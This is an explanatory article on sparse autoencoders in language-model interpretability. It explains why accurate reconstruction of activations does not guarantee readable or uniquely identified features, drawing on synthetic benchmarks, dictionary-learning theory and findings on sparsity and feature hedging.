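# Why a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while its features remain hard to read

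## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can name. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model computes its outputs. Researchers first got SAEs to work on small language models in 2023. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million parts on the activity of GPT-4. Training makes an SAE good at reproducing the activity it receives but does not directly make the parts nameable, so an SAE can reproduce activity well and still have parts that are hard to name.

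### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but researchers usually can't interpret a language model's activation vector by finding out what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that stands for only one concept monosemantic.

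The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If a model has more concepts to track than its activation vectors have numbers, it can give each concept a direction in the space of activation vectors instead of its own neuron. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, a reading along one also picks up a little of every other concept present. This interference is usually small if most concepts are absent from most tokens.

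*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in two dimensions, using three directions of length 1, each 120 degrees from the next. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero gives t, 0 and 0, which is correct. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, they cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as if no concept were present. Packing three concepts into two dimensions therefore works only as long as they rarely occur together.

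Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks on synthetic inputs with more features than the network had dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension, but when they were rare, it stored extra features in overlapping directions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, despite the idea's popularity, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues illustrate one such cause with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different next token. The model's average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two. The model therefore predicts better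 with a polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If each activation vector is the sum of a few directions from a very large set, it might be possible to recover that set from a large enough sample of vectors. An SAE attempts this. Its hidden layer is usually much wider than its input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's is narrower. Each hidden unit in an SAE is called a latent, and only a few latents may be active at a time.

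For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a value for every latent, and the decoder adds up the directions of those that came out above zero:

z = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E is the encoder's matrix of weights, a and b are fixed offsets that training also learns, and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. The columns of D are the latents' directions, and together they make up the dictionary. The vector x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

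loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second, S(z), grows with the activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight.

The main types of SAE differ in how they keep z sparse. In the original type, σ is the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, and S(z) is the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty), which pushes weak latents to zero but also shrinks strong ones slightly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch of tokens, so the average number of active latents per token is k, but the number can vary between tokens. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, keeps only values above it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

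In the L1 version, the penalty can be reduced without making the latents sparser. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of its direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Implementations therefore typically fix the length of each direction at 1, as Barez and colleagues explain.

Recovering thousands of latent values from a few hundred numbers is impossible unless the values are sparse, and even then the exact problem is computationally hard. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-step encoder partly because it scales to billions of vectors and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find structure that the model itself cannot access.

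### Four numbers, and a small example

Four quantities describe how well an SAE reconstructs and how sparsely. Take N tokens with activation vectors x₁ to x_N.

- The reconstruction error, or MSE, is the mean squared distance between vectors and reconstructions: MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖².
- Explained variance compares that error with the error of always guessing the mean vector x̄: EV = 1 − MSE / V, where V = (1/N) Σ ‖xₜ − x̄‖². A perfect SAE scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0.
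- L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token: L0 = (1/N) Σ nₜ, where nₜ counts the latents above zero on token t.
- The firing frequency of latent i is the share of tokens on which it fires: pᵢ = mᵢ / N, where mᵢ counts those tokens.

This example uses three tokens, each with a two-number activation vector, and an SAE with four latents. The latents' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the decoder's offset is zero.

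| Token | Activation vector | Values of latents 1 to 4 | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 3) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Second | (2, −3) | 2, 0, 3, 0 | (2, −3) | 0 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 4, 0, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 1 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce these values. Latent 2, for instance, could take the second number of the vector and subtract 1. That gives 2, −4 and −1 on the three tokens, and ReLU turns the negatives into zeros. On the first token, the latent is 2, but the exact value would be 3. An L1 penalty causes this kind of shortfall.

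The squared errors add up to 2, so the MSE is 2/3, or about 0.67. The mean vector is (3, 0), and the three vectors lie at squared distances 10, 10 and 4 from it, so V is 8. Explained variance is therefore 1 − 0.67/8, or about 0.92. Gao and colleagues instead report the error divided by V, which is one minus the explained variance, or about 0.08 here. Two latents fire on the first token, two on the second and one on the third, so L0 is 5/3, or about 1.67. The firing frequencies of the four latents are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

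The frequencies always add up to L0, so L0 alone doesn't show how the firing is spread across latents. In the example, one latent fires on every token, an extreme case of what researchers call a dense latent, and another never fires. In a real SAE, a latent like the second is called "dead"; Gao and colleagues use the term for one that has not fired for 10 million tokens.

Real SAEs are far larger and, relative to their size, much sparser. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the Qwen3 language models. They aimed for an L0 of 80 or 160, so at most about one latent in a hundred fires on a typical token.

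The arithmetic above didn't require knowing what the three tokens were. That is convenient for training, but it also means a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while its latents remain hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues set further criteria for a useful decomposition. A person should be able to describe when each latent is active, the latent's effects on the rest of the model should fit that description, and the latents together should account for a good part of what the layer does. They looked for a single number that would track success as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

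### Latents, concepts and true features

Much of the literature uses the word "feature" for three different things, which are easy to confuse. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and whoever trains the SAE chooses how many there are. A concept is a property of the text that a person can describe, such as "legal language" or "starts with S". A true feature is a direction that the model itself uses for one concept. Researchers know the true features for certain only in synthetic data, where they put them in themselves.

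Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for the value of a latent, and reserve "interpretable feature" for one whose values follow a single concept. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for a structure in the model's activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. Shi and colleagues prefer to call the SAE's units "latents", because a match between these units and the model's features has to be shown. They also repeat a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

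### From good reconstruction to concepts

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggests that if every activation vector can be rebuilt as a sparse sum of certain directions, those directions may be the network's features. This reasoning, which leads from a well-trained SAE to claims about a model's concepts, has three premises.

1. A model's activation vectors are sparse sums of directions, one for each concept.
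2. The SAE reconstructs these vectors accurately from a few latents per token.
3. Only the true directions allow a reconstruction that is both accurate and sparse.

Therefore the SAE's latents are the model's concepts.

The first premise is probably true of some concepts and false of others. Barez and colleagues call the claim that concepts are directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The days of the week are a well-known possible exception. Some models appear to arrange them around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, in which case no single direction represents the position in the week. Shi and colleagues note that this is disputed, because several correlated directions squeezed together can also produce a circle.

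Explained variance and L0 test the second premise, which usually holds fairly well. He et al. found substantial explained variance at nearly every layer and site they tried. They also found that L0 had only a limited effect on it, so explained variance would help little in choosing between their sparser and denser SAEs.

People dispute the third premise. A respectable argument for it comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its theorems guarantee that only one sparse code fits the data if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary's directions are distinct enough from one another. But those theorems assume the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn its dictionary from the same vectors it is trying to explain, and nobody has shown that the conditions hold inside a language model. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026),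 in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that work with SAEs often relies on something like this premise, sometimes without stating it, and prove that it can fail. Some failures are clear without a theorem. For example, if two true features always occur together, reconstruction gives no reliable way to separate them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

SAEs produce many latents that people can read. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and argue that the typical latent is interpretable. Early examples included latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Peng and colleagues list later examples, including a latent that fires on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. Another, from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, fires on complaints about congressional inaction.

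Two large evaluations found SAEs no better than simple baselines at detecting a concept chosen in advance or steering a model towards one, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues responded that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. That seems a fair reading of the results so far, but it relies more on the third premise. Someone exploring doesn't have the labelled examples that could be used to check a latent for a known concept, and may assume that a latent represents a concept because the reconstruction was good.

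## Why low reconstruction error does not settle which features are learned

In a few extreme cases, an SAE reconstructs activations with no error and still reveals nothing about the model. These cases show most clearly that an accurate and sparse reconstruction does not require the true directions.

### Perfect reconstructions that reveal nothing

For activation vectors with d entries, an SAE with 2d latents can reconstruct every vector exactly. Each entry has two latents, one pointing along its axis that fires when the entry is positive, and one pointing the opposite way that fires when it is negative. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so each pair recovers its entry, and at most d latents fire at once. The latents carry the same information as the original entries, split by sign, so if the neurons were polysemantic, the latents are too. The same construction works with any d directions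 at right angles to one another, so infinitely many dictionaries have an explained variance of 1.

A sparsity term can favor one set of features over another when both reconstruct equally well. With the ordinary axes, the vector (3, 4) activates two latents, with values 3 and 4. If the axes are rotated so that one points along (0.6, 0.8), the same vector activates a single latent, with value 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 7 to 5. If many vectors lie along the rotated axes, the penalty favors those axes over other rotations. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as sparsity breaking a rotational symmetry, since most rotations of a sparse code make it dense.

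The dictionary of 2d latents is also far too dense to pass for a good SAE. A vector in Google's Gemma 2 2B model has 2,304 numbers, so about 2,304 latents would fire on each token. *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), recommends comparing SAEs with an L0 (the average number of latents that fire per token) between 20 and 200. Still, Nelson and colleagues point to evidence that trained dictionaries often resemble the 2d construction in containing pairs of nearly opposite directions, because most SAEs don't let a latent take negative values.

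Even a very sparse SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and offer no insight. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1. Such an SAE is easy to construct for any finite set of tokens. Each token gets its own latent, pointing in the same direction as the token's activation vector, and only the strongest latent fires. A vector's projection is largest along its own direction, where it equals the vector's length, so the right latent fires with exactly the right value. Explained variance is 1, but the dictionary only lists the directions of the tokens' activation vectors.

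A sparse autoencoder can mix concepts that always occur together into one latent, even at an ordinary width and L0. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions a and b of length 1, and both have strength 1 whenever they occur. Two separate latents reconstruct their sum exactly, with an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2. One latent pointing halfway between a and b also reconstructs it exactly, with an L0 of 1 and a penalty of about 1.41. The sparsity term, which helped to choose between rotated axes, here favours the latent that mixes the two concepts.

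Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to a person who looks out of the same window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. The person might need only one word, "sidewalktree", to describe the view. Once a tree appears alone, the person needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first, and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" become the better choice. The benefit of separate words depends on how often the tree appears alone. Similarly, an SAE with only the merged latent makes a squared error of ½ on a token where *a* occurs alone. If that happens on one token in 100,000, separating the two concepts lowers the average reconstruction error by 0.000005.

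### How squared error weighs concepts

The same arithmetic applies to any concept that an SAE misses. Suppose a concept has strength s, occurs on a share p of tokens, and points at right angles to everything else in the vector. An SAE without a latent for it makes a squared error of s² on those tokens and none on the rest, so the concept adds about p · s² to the reconstruction error, though the decoder's fixed offset can reduce this slightly. For a concept of strength 1, the added error is about equal to the concept's frequency.

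Missing a concept that occurs on 5% of tokens therefore adds as much reconstruction error as missing 5,000 equally strong concepts that each occur on 0.001% of tokens. Strength can offset rarity because the error depends on the square of a concept's strength. Missing a concept of strength 10 on 0.05% of tokens adds as much error as missing one of strength 1 on 5%. But missing a rare concept of ordinary strength hardly affects the error, even if a researcher is looking for that concept.

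### Tests with known features

Researchers can measure how much this matters on synthetic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. Each synthetic vector was the sum of about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1. In one version, all features were equally frequent. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6%, closer to the long tail that researchers see in practice.

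They then trained four types of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents must reconstruct the vector on their own, then a larger group containing them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the number active at once, neither of which anyone knows for a real model. For each true feature, they found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

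| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies | Explained variance, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.71 |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.71 |

When the true features were equally frequent, the three unsuccessful SAE types still had an explained variance of about 0.67. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. When the frequencies were unequal, explained variance didn't distinguish an SAE that had found 43% of the features from one that had found 7%.

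The features that the SAEs did find were almost all among the most frequent, as we would expect, since frequent features contribute more to the total squared error. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most frequent tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all occurrences, and the rarer half for less than 1%. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more of the moderately frequent features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

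These percentages are limited evidence about real SAEs for two reasons. First, an explained variance of 0.71 is not very high, so a defender of SAEs could reply that these SAEs did not reconstruct well. Second, the features in the data interfered with each other unusually strongly. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features together produce random interference of almost 0.5 along the direction of an absent feature. Among some 3,180 absent features, dozens will have a reading above 1, the typical strength of a feature that is present. An encoder that simply read off the true directions would therefore often choose the wrong latents. For 80 active features with random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be only about 0.19.

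Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents, which reduces the number of other representations that training could settle on. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models, because it disappeared when they compared SAEs trained on real activations with partly random SAEs.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a less crowded and more realistic test. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once, so the interference is about 0.2 of a typical strength. Most features belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings in these hierarchies are never active together. Other features are correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a real model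 has more features than any SAE has latents.

The benchmark compares an SAE with the true features in several ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features when each latent is paired with a different feature and the pairs are chosen to maximize total similarity. Uniqueness is the number of different true features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents. F1 treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It is high only if the feature is present on most tokens where the latent fires and the latent fires on most tokens where the feature is present.

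Matryoshka SAEs had the best feature recovery (MCC and F1) but poor reconstruction (explained variance), while Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the reverse pattern. No SAE exceeded an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers with access to the right answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the vectors contained the information that the SAEs failed to isolate.

Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time. At each of k steps, they pick the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the vector and subtract its contribution. This can select an absent feature whose direction happens to overlap with those of the features present. Suppose features a and b are present, at right angles and each with strength 1, and the dictionary also has a direction halfway between them that belongs to an absent feature. The vector's projection is 1 along a or b but 1.41 along the direction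 between them, so the procedure selects the absent feature and reconstructs the vector perfectly in one step.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether something like this was happening by varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed, so that fewer dimensions meant more overlap between features. More overlap raised the explained variance of the Matching Pursuit SAE, while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for every other type of SAE they tested. They conclude that a more powerful encoder can overfit the overlaps between features, and suggest that this may be why simple encoders have been hard to beat.

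Changing the data also sometimes moved reconstruction and feature recovery in opposite directions. When feature strengths varied more, explained variance fell but MCC rose. When features were more strongly correlated, explained variance rose for most SAE types and F1 fell slightly, which fits earlier findings that SAEs reconstruct better by mixing correlated features in one latent.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their own four SAEs on this benchmark. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 had an explained variance of 0.89, and its average best similarity to the true features was 0.49. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 had nearly the same explained variance, 0.90, but a similarity of 0.64. Both reconstructions are good by ordinary standards, which weakens the argument that SAEs miss features only when they reconstruct badly. Matryoshka SAEs came last in this comparison but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's,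 possibly because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka loss to keep more latents alive.

In both tests, every vector is a sparse sum of directions by design, so the first premise of the argument holds and the failures can't be due to concepts that aren't directions. But nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so neither test can show what share of a real model's features an SAE finds.

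### When sparse codes are unique

The best theoretical defence of SAEs comes from dictionary learning, the mathematical study of the problem SAEs are meant to solve. Compressed sensing deals with whether a known dictionary allows only one sparse code, and dictionary learning also deals with whether the data allow only one dictionary.

For a known dictionary, whether a vector can have more than one sparse code depends on the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that can be combined with nonzero weights to give zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard condition that if the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different codes with m or fewer active latents. If two such codes gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible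 when the spark is above 2m.

The random directions in Korznikov and colleagues' test almost certainly meet this condition. In 100 dimensions, any 101 directions are linearly dependent, but 100 random ones practically never are, so the spark is 101 and codes with up to 50 active features are unique. Each vector had about 20 active features and therefore only one correct sparse code, yet three of the four SAE types didn't find the features. The uniqueness of a code does not guarantee that training will find it or that a one-step encoder could compute it.

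No one can check the condition directly for a real SAE, because computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable. Spark also applies only to exact reconstructions. When there is some error, the usual requirement is the *restricted isometry property*, which says that the directions in any small set must be nearly at right angles to each other. Verifying this would mean checking every possible combination of latents, and the nearly opposite pairs in trained dictionaries would violate it.

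A simpler test uses only the largest overlap μ between any two directions, and guarantees a unique code if fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) latents are active. In the SynthSAEBench data, the average feature overlaps its nearest neighbour by about 0.15, so the guarantee covers at most three active features, whereas the data have 34. This bound is for the worst case, and random directions usually allow unique codes with far more active latents, so failing the test doesn't show that the codes are ambiguous.

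Nelson and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can occur by constructing a dictionary for which every sufficiently sparse and accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have all the same feature directions but activate latents for different concepts on the same sentence.

Guaranteeing a unique dictionary requires stronger assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries for the same data must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their directions. Both dictionaries must give unique codes with k active latents and reconstruct the data perfectly, and the data must include a suitable set of k · C(n, k)² vectors. Here n is the number of latents, and C(n,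 k) is the number of ways to choose k of them.

For 16 latents with 3 active, the theorem requires 940,800 vectors. Song and colleagues tested this case in 8 dimensions with only 50,000 vectors, and a TopK SAE still came very close to the true features, with an MCC of 0.97 against 0.63 for a standard SAE. The theorem evidently requires more data than is necessary. But for 4,096 latents with 40 active, it requires more than 10¹⁹⁰ vectors, and it assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

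*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a recovery result for SAEs by Cui and colleagues, which it describes as requiring extreme sparsity and feature directions with no positive overlap. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can meet the second requirement, as the positive and negative axes do. Superposition is supposed to let a model store far more features than that.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a more general defence. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, that these directions don't overlap too much, and that every combination of K directions occurs with varied enough strengths. They then prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can reconstruct the vectors exactly with fewer than K active directions, and that any with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K.

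Their assumptions exclude all the extreme dictionaries described earlier, because plus and minus axes overlap completely, a dictionary with one latent per token has no size limit, and a merged latent works only if some combinations of concepts never occur. But some combinations never do occur in language. For example, no token has both S and T as its first letter.

A second theorem in the same paper drops this requirement and needs only that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies. According to this "recovery principle", a dictionary too small for all the features will approximately recover the most prevalent ones, provided its sparsity is appropriate and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Larger dictionaries will recover the same features and add rarer ones.

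By this principle, an SAE that is too small should find only the frequent features, which makes the results on synthetic data look less like a failure. But size can't explain the result in Korznikov and colleagues' test, where the SAEs had a latent for every feature. With the true directions and the right codes, those SAEs could have brought the error close to zero. Their explained variance was only 0.71, so they were probably far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Nobody knows whether SAEs on language models are close enough, because the lowest possible error there is unknown.

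### Different runs, different latents

If reconstruction determined the dictionary, SAEs that reconstruct equally well should have the same latents. Researchers can test this on real models without knowing the true features by training an SAE twice from different random seeds and comparing the results. Song and colleagues cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which the overlap between two standard SAEs was sometimes as low as 30%. Song and colleagues got better agreement from TopK SAEs on language-model activations, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. That is well above chance, but the average could still include many latents with no real counterpart.

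Nelson and colleagues compared which latents fire as well as their directions, using SAEs with 4,096 latents on the small language model Pythia-160M. They started with a TopK SAE and allowed latents to take negative values, then added a penalty for overlap between directions, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its choice of latents several times. In the table, shared firing is the number of latents that fire on a token in both runs, divided by the number that fire on it in either run.

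| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions between runs | Shared firing between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On real activations, the SAE with the lowest error was the least reproducible on both measures. On synthetic data, however, the multi-step encoder cut the error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised the similarity between runs from 0.93 to 0.999. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the dictionary and the data, the differences between runs vanish as the error approaches zero.

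The amount of training data makes a similar difference. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They measured reconstruction by how well the language model still predicted text when the reconstructions replaced its activations. By this measure, the SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens were generally very close to the one trained on 500 million.

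The latents took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a standard ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. The threshold is strict, and at 5 million tokens two-thirds of the BatchTopK latents already had a recognisable counterpart. But counterparts can differ in meaning, as in one pair with a middling similarity, where the smaller run's latent fired on medical topics and the reference latent on mathematical expressions and code.

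Peng, Kleinberg and Garg report more stability than this. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector. In an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in every larger SAE trained on the same data. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of latents matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. These results make it hard to dismiss SAE latents as arbitrary, but 41–74% of latents still depended on the training text. Some of that dependence is expected if different texts contain different concepts.

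Two SAEs can learn different features without either being wrong, because each might have found a different part of a larger set of true features. But a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, described by Ghosh and colleagues, points to a less favourable explanation. It found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. Each run seems to learn the same subspaces but different axes within them, much as any full set of perpendicular axes can reconstruct a vector perfectly.

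## How many latents should fire on a token

Researchers almost always report L0 beside the reconstruction error, because an SAE can lower its error by using more latents. Most researchers treat L0 as a free choice that trades a shorter description against a more accurate one. But recent experiments suggest that each SAE has a right value of L0, or at least a right range, and that latents mix concepts when L0 is too low or too high.

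### The plot of error against L0

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used the standard method for comparing types of SAE. They fixed the dictionary at about 131,000 latents and trained each type at several levels of sparsity on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE is a point on a plot of a measure of error against L0, and the points for each type form a curve. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) explains that the best SAEs should lie at the lower left, where both numbers are small. By this standard, JumpReLU SAEs did at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than a third type, Gated SAEs.

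Latents from the SAEs with the better curve were not more readable. Five people judged 405 latents from SAEs with an L0 near 20, 75 or 150, and found the three types of SAE about equally interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues write that the plot has dominated SAE development and call it a "necessary but not sufficient" test. *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses the same plot but adds that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

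Two SAEs with the same L0 and mean squared error can preserve different information, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves with a two-dimensional example. Suppose one token contains only concept A and another only concept B, each with strength 1. One SAE returns A at half strength and B at full strength, and a second SAE does the reverse. Both have an L0 of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.125. The second SAE is better for reading A from the reconstruction, but both are at the same point on the plot.

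### When L0 is too high

An SAE that may use more latents than there are concepts present can split each concept among several latents. Suppose A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1 and never occur together. The correct SAE has one latent for each and needs only one at a time. If two may fire at once, the following three latents reconstruct just as well:

- one that points halfway between A and B
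- one that points halfway between A and the opposite of B
- one that points halfway between B and the opposite of A

When A is present, the first two latents fire with a value of about 0.71 each. Their B parts cancel, and their A parts add up to exactly 1. When B is present, the first and third latents do the same for B. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute all of this, and the reconstruction error is zero, yet the first latent fires for both concepts and all three directions are mixtures of A and B. The correct dictionary also has zero error, so squared error doesn't favour either one.

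Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, and measured how well the best single latent could predict each of 61 labelled properties of text. The score rose with L0 at first but had fallen by an L0 of 512, where many latents fire on a large share of tokens. They also found that TopK SAEs become fitted to the k used in training. Letting a trained SAE use slightly more latents per token reduced the reconstruction error a little, but letting it use many more increased the error substantially.

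A milder version of the problem appears well before that extreme. On the SynthSAEBench data, where the true features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, latents detected more occurrences of their features but also fired more often when those features were absent.

### Feature hedging

Too little capacity does more harm, because mixing concepts in one latent then lowers the squared error. Suppose an SAE has only one latent. Concept A occurs alone on 20% of tokens and together with B on another 20%, and the remaining tokens contain neither. The directions of A and B are again perpendicular and of length 1, and the latent fires with strength 1 whenever A is present.

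| Decoder direction | Squared error where A is alone | Squared error where A and B occur together | Mean error over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A + 0.5B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The mixed direction adds too much of B on one group of tokens and too little on the other, by half of B each time. Because the errors are squared, two half-sized errors add up to less than one full-sized error, and the mean error falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The latent fires on the same tokens in both cases, so L0 doesn't change. If the latent's strength can also vary between tokens, as it can in a real SAE, a mixed direction brings the error below 0.08.

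Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect in *Feature Hedging* (2025). The reconstruction term of the loss causes it, whereas the sparsity term causes feature absorption, in which a specific latent stops a more general one from firing.

How much of B the latent takes in depends on how A and B are correlated. For a latent that fires exactly where A is present, always with strength 1, and a decoder with an offset, the lowest squared error comes from this amount:

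amount of B in the latent = P(B | A) − P(B | not A)

On tokens where the latent doesn't fire, the best guess for B is its average strength across those tokens, which the offset can supply. When the latent fires, it has to add the difference between that average and B's average strength on the tokens where the latent fires. In the example, B occurs on half the tokens with A and on none of the others, so the difference is 0.5.

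Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with one latent on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature A was present on 25% of tokens, and they varied how often B accompanied it. The simple rule fits what they found:

| Relation between A and B | P(B given A) | P(B without A) | Amount of B by the rule | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A only |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A plus about a quarter as much B |
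| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A plus some B, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A minus some B |

In the independent case, the decoder's offset learned B with a strength of 0.2, as the rule predicts. A high L1 penalty prevented mixing only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a latent that has mixed in some B also fires on tokens where B occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the last case, and where B occurs only with A, mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. With a second latent, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

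To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been covering part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents all showed some hedging, and it was far worse in those with 4,096 or fewer.

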